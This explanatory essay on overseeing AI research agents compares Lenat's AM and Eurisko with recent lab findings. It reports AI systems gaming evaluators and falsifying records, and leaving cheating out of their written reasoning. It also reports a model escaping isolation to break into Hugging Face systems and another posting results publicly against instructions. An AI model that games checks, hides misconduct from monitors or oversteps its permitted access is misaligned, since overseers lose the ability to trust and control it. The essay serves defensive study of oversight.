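Written reasoning can become less informative even as a model's behavior improves. OpenAI found that Astra was less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI had judged Sol's misbehavior in coding tasks from its reasoning. If it used the same method for Astra, some of the drop in serious flags could come from Astra writing down less of its misbehavior.

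Researchers can also compare an agent's score with a result that the agent can't influence. *Reward Hacking in Self-Improving Code Agents* examines thousands of runs by agents that improve code, including GPU kernels, and tests their work on tasks that the agents never see. A score that rises on the visible tests but not on the hidden ones suggests gaming, regardless of the model's own account of its methods.

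The full record of a run can also reveal problems that don't show in its paper. Luo and colleagues had a language model check 800 examples for the four faults they had studied. Half of the examples contained the fault in question, and the researchers had planted some of the faults. Given only the finished papers, the model was right 51% of the time, about the same as guessing. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74% of the time, but it raised a false alarm on 30% of the examples without the fault.

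## What does the record imply for overseeing research agents?

The older programs suggest several precautions for anyone who runs a research agent. Each has a drawback, and current evidence supports some better than others.

### Keep the evaluator out of reach

Lenat stopped rules like H59 with a block of code that Eurisko could not modify. The Darwin Gödel Machine used a similar remedy about forty years later, hiding the code of its check from the agents. OpenAI's o3 cheated far more often on tasks where it could see the scoring code. The safest arrangement is to run the evaluator on a separate system that accepts only the finished work.

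This keeps the agent from changing the evaluator, but an agent can exploit a flawed measure without changing anything. Eurisko's crews of 101 followed the published rules exactly. A checker that tests a function only at 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1 will miss negative values between 0.3 and 0.4, however well the developers protect it.

Changing the test each time helps somewhat. A checker that picked 20 random points would have an 88% chance of hitting that gap at least once (1 − 0.9²⁰), but only a 2% chance if the function were negative over an interval 0.001 wide. To remove the flaw, somebody has to notice it and write a better test.

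Hiding the evaluator also makes honest work slower, since an agent can't easily fix a failure it can't examine. One compromise is to let the agent see some practice tests but keep the final tests hidden.

A protected evaluator can also be wrong about the world. Lenat warned that a discovery program can't go beyond the knowledge in its simulator. With a simulator based on Newton's physics, it might find Newton's laws but not Einstein's. So people still need a way to revise the evaluator when a surprising result turns out to be right.

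### Keep reasons and logs

AM destroyed the information behind its choices unless the user asked for it quickly. This loss mattered because AM's reasons determined its choices. Their ratings went straight into the priority formula, so anyone with the numbers could work out why one task had ranked above another.

Keeping those numbers would have taken little memory. The task of checking the examples of primes needed seven numbers (four ratings and three Worths). At that rate, a typical run of 200 tasks would have produced 1,400 numbers, and AM had about 100,000 list cells. Recording the examples behind each rating would have taken more memory.

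Eurisko kept better records. For the war game it created over a hundred entries for tasks, with names like FocusOnEnergyGun. According to Lenat, each entry recorded when and for how long Eurisko had worked on its task, why, and with what results. Eurisko's rules could search these entries for patterns, such as a kind of task that was slow but usually worthwhile. But H59 had falsified records in the same system, so logs need as much protection as the evaluator.

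Today's agents write far more about their reasons than AM did, but no formula connects what they write to what they choose. A model can state a reason that had no influence on what it did, or leave out one that did.

The evidence from 2026 is mixed on whether agents reveal cheating in their reasoning. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model, built to work on its own for long periods, that once wrote in its reasoning that it was working around a security check. But AISI found that models often cheated without mentioning it, and GPT-6 Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to write down anything incriminating. A mention of cheating in an agent's reasoning is therefore good evidence that it cheated, but the lack of one is only weak evidence of honesty.

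A log of the agent's commands and files, kept by a separate system, doesn't have this problem, though it shows only what the agent did, not why. Reviewers also need to see the whole sequence, because OpenAI found that each step of a long run could look acceptable while the steps together led to something nobody would have approved.

Monitoring an agent's written reasoning takes a lot of computing power. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI's expanded monitoring of written reasoning uses about 20% as much computing power as the monitored models. The system also monitors a model's internal state, which could help when the written reasoning is incomplete.

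### Give people the authority to interrupt

Lenat wrote that Eurisko "always has the initiative" and that "the user can request but never demand". When a user wanted to define or change a concept, Eurisko put the request on its agenda with a very high but finite priority, so another task could still come first. It also dealt with interruptions quickly, but only because it had rules of courtesy. Since Eurisko could rewrite its own rules, it might have removed these. Lenat does not report that this happened, and he could still end a run.

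Eurisko also behaved differently for different audiences. With AI researchers it stayed in full control, because Lenat thought they enjoyed watching a program do that. For mathematicians, it was designed to "simulate being a quite subservient program". An agent's deferential manner is therefore poor evidence that people can stop it, and they need to test whether they can.

OpenAI has built a way to stop research agents that doesn't depend on their cooperation. The company outlined its current safeguards in November in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to a detailed summary in the Japanese newspaper 日本時事新聞, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a central "Control Room" can halt a research job's model output within 35 seconds of an order. The Control Room acts on the systems that run the model, so the stop works even if a researcher forgot to include a stop function in the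 job's program.

A fast shutoff switch helps only if someone decides to use it. On September 20, an agent in training got limited internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later, but the job ran for about two and a half hours before it was stopped. If most of that time went into deciding what to do, cutting the shutdown itself to 35 seconds would have saved little time. OpenAI now stops a job automatically when it detects that a model has reached the internet.

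In August, the company had already announced a time limit. According to The Next Web, the plan stops a run if staff can't clear a warning within 30 minutes. It is unclear why the September job ran so much longer.

Stopping an agent can't undo some of its actions. OpenAI's long-running model was working on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The company had told it to post its results only on an internal Slack channel, but it also posted them publicly on GitHub. OpenAI closed the post quickly, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it. It is better to require permission before an agent publishes, deletes data or sends messages outside the company.

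The main drawback of interrupting agents is false alarms. Stopping 10,000 agents for half an hour wastes 5,000 agent-hours. After OpenAI paused access to the long-running model, it added a monitor that can pause a session and alert the user, who may let the work continue if the alarm was false. The first version was deliberately cautious, and the company has since tuned it to interrupt less often. The user probably understands the work best but also wants it finished, so sending serious warnings to someone else would be sensible.

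### Budget human review

When Lenat was weeding Eurisko's rules, he checked the results after about every 12 hours of machine time. Reviewing current agents at that rate would take far more work. OpenAI's Navier–Stokes run used up to 10,000 agents for 88 hours, or at most 880,000 agent-hours, which would require up to about 73,000 reviews. At ten minutes each, that many reviews would take about 12,000 hours, so about 140 people would have to review continuously to keep up with the run.

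Each review would also have more work to cover. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports METR's estimate that Claude Mythos Preview could complete tasks that take a person at least 16 hours, or about two working days. Reviewing only the finished products would still take too long. If one mathematician needed a 40-hour week to check each of the 722 papers OpenAI published in October, the job would take about 14 years.

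People can closely review only a sample of runs. If 16% of runs involve cheating, the rate METR found among successful runs on long tasks, then 18 randomly chosen runs give a 95% chance of including at least one case. If the rate is 0.7%, as it was for o3 on a broad set of software tasks, the same chance requires more than 400 runs. A random sample is a good way to find out whether an agent cheats at all, but it can't show that a particular result outside the sample is sound.

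Automated reviewers can read everything, but people then have to deal with their warnings. The language model that Luo and colleagues tested on full logs was right 74% of the time and raised a false alarm on 30% of the sound examples. Since half the examples had a fault, it must have caught about 78% of the faulty ones. The table applies those rates to 1,000 runs:

| Share of runs with a fault | Faulty runs flagged | Sound runs flagged | Share of warnings that are false |
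|---|---|---|---|
| 16% | 125 of 160 | 252 of 840 | 67% |
| 0.7% | 5 of 7 | 298 of 993 | 98% |

This is only an illustration, because Luo and colleagues studied different faults, and newer reviewers are probably better. But when faults are rare, most flags from even a fairly good reviewer are false alarms. People who see 60 false alarms for every real problem will probably start to dismiss the flags.

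A laboratory can respond by running fewer agents, accepting less review, or reserving people's time for the most important decisions. The last option seems best for most research. People could check the choice of question, any change to the evaluator, any result that other work will depend on, and a random sample of the rest.

### Check novelty and replicate independently

HR, Adam and the AI Scientist all treated known results as new because they had searched too little of the literature, or searched it badly. Eurisko had a similar problem with its own concepts, and Lenat wanted it to detect quickly when a "new" concept was really an old one. It did this by comparing the slots that define each concept. If a definition was a list of conditions, Eurisko ignored their order. If it was a procedure, Eurisko could run both versions on some test inputs and compare the answers. Lenat found this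 worked well enough in practice, though two procedures can agree on every test input and differ elsewhere.

Research ideas written in ordinary language are harder to compare. Gupta and Pruthi's experts found plagiarism in AI-written work when they looked for it, so someone should be assigned specifically to look for earlier versions of an idea. This takes expert time, but it can save the much greater effort of repeating a project.

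Replication has become easier because agents can do much of it. Anthropic reports that AI systems could reproduce results about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had nearly mastered it fifteen months later. Replication remains important because only six of the 19 discoveries CodeScientist reported survived outside checks.

The second attempt has to be independent, though. Suppose a false result has a 10% chance of passing a check. It would pass two independent checks 1% of the time, but if both checks use the same faulty test code, the chance stays at 10%. A different agent with the same evaluator may therefore add little evidence. A better check is a test that another team writes from a description of the claim.

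Several later record-breaking entries, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, cited the method in the contest entry that OpenAI's model posted without permission. Those citations are a kind of independent check, and they suggest the result was useful even though the model had broken its instructions. Overseers have to judge an agent's conduct and its results separately, because a result can be correct despite a breach without excusing it.

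Replicating every result would at least double the cost of research. The most urgent results to replicate are those that other work builds on, such as the one about the zeros of the zeta function, which four other papers in OpenAI's October release cited.

Outsiders can also check a developer's account of its own system. Most of what we know about AM and Eurisko comes from Lenat, and AI companies today write most of the reports on their own models. *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, conceding that although the company's reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Amodei proposes that outside evaluators work inside companies with nearly the same access as employees. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) reports that Anthropic has begun doing this.

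### Watch for repetition and narrowing

Lenat treated any regular behavior in AM as a sign of trouble. He had better measurements in Eurisko, which timed its functions to catch endless loops and counted the tasks on each topic's agenda. When one agenda had more than four times the average, a rule suggested splitting it into about three.

Similar counts would be useful for research agents. The simplest is the share of new ideas that differ from earlier ones. This share fell steadily when Si and colleagues asked a model for 4,000 ideas on a topic. Removing duplicates before review also saves time. At five minutes per idea, reading only the 200 distinct ideas instead of all 4,000 would cut the time from 333 hours to 17.

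Another useful measure is the effective number of topics an agent is working on. You can calculate it by squaring each topic's share of the effort, adding the squares and dividing 1 by the total. Eurisko started with eight topics, and an equal split among them would give 8. If one topic took 65% of the effort and the other seven took 5% each, the result would be about 2.3, even though all eight were active.

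These measures take little effort, but a low number isn't necessarily bad. An agent trying to prove one theorem should be narrow, and Lenat himself misjudged AM's work on numbers with many divisors. A warning about narrowing should therefore trigger human review rather than an automatic stop.

Agents may also learn to raise the count of distinct ideas without producing new ones. If developers reward an agent for this count, it can make superficial changes to an idea until the software no longer detects a duplicate. The count is more trustworthy when only the overseers use it.

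### Reviews and delays at the laboratories

Eurisko used its new rules while it was still testing whether they were any good, sometimes following them only part of the time. AI companies face a similar decision about whether, and how much, to use a new model to help build the next one before they have finished evaluating it.

OpenAI divides a model's life into three stages: research, use by its own staff and public release. The company reviews both the model and its safeguards before each new stage, according to 日本時事新聞. During research it relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, because it doesn't think training a model to behave well is enough alone to prevent harm. The move to staff use is a big step because the model can then reach the internet, internal messages and the company's source code.

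OpenAI adopted stricter rules after one of its models escaped isolation during a test in July and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, from August, cites this incident as one reason for stronger monitoring and security. A month later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this would be a *safety case*, an evidence-based argument about the risk like those used in aviation, but OpenAI says it is still working towards that.

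Anthropic's approach puts more emphasis on time. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for slower progress in capabilities so that work on preventing risks could keep up. Amodei's November essay proposes that developers wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable new model to improve the capabilities of future ones. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. It has also delayed a training run, as *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reported.

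Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates how much these waiting periods would slow AI progress if companies applied them throughout:

| Waiting period | Delay to fully automated AI research | Delay to automating nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | About 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

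These are medians from a model with very uncertain inputs. The estimate for 60 to 90 days also assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Anthropic's six-week training delay has a much smaller estimated effect, pushing back dangerous capabilities by two or three days, because the company's other research continues.

Lifland supports waiting periods but wants longer ones, along with limits on the computing power companies use for AI research. He thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years and probably an international agreement. Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development infeasible and undesirable. Both think the wait would be useful, but they disagree about how much time people need.

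How people use the wait also matters. The failures of OpenAI's long-running model showed up in limited use by staff, not in its existing tests. Leaving the model unused for 90 days would not have revealed them. Amodei's rule would allow other uses in the meantime, so a company could give the new model ordinary work under close monitoring and study the failures before letting it help build a successor.

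### Can hand-written programs teach us about trained models?

There is a good case that we can't learn much from the early discovery programs about overseeing research agents. One person wrote all of AM's heuristics and could read any of them, whereas developers don't write a language model's behavior rule by rule. AM may also have owed much of its success to the match between Lisp and mathematics, so its lessons may not apply even to other programs of its time.

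Amodei has made a similar objection to studying much newer systems. Ball reports his view that studying the alignment risks of AI models from 2023 was like experimenting on bacteria to learn human psychology, because those models could not act as coherent agents. If those models were too simple, AM and Eurisko should be even less informative.

The comparison with bacteria is a good one, but biologists did learn a lot about human genes from bacteria, because the basic machinery is similar, even though they learned nothing about human psychology. Similarly, we can't learn from AM and Eurisko how a trained model reasons or whether it would try to deceive anyone, but they can show what may go wrong when a program searches for high scores and has access to the records behind them. Both Eurisko and the Darwin Gödel Machine had these features.

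For most of these precautions, recent evidence, including that from the Darwin Gödel Machine, is stronger than the evidence from Eurisko because it includes counts, controlled comparisons and accounts from outsiders. Eurisko is still useful evidence because it was so simple. H59 gained credit for other rules' work even though the program had no training on human text, no concept of cheating and no wish to avoid detection. So making a model more honest may reduce this kind of failure, but it can't be the only protection in a system that generates many variants and keeps the highest-scoring ones.

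The older programs are a poorer guide to problems that come from training or from long runs. OpenAI found that its models became worse at remembering their instructions as a run went on, and that training them to remember helped. Lenat's accounts gave no reason to expect this, since Eurisko's rules stayed in memory until something changed or deleted them.
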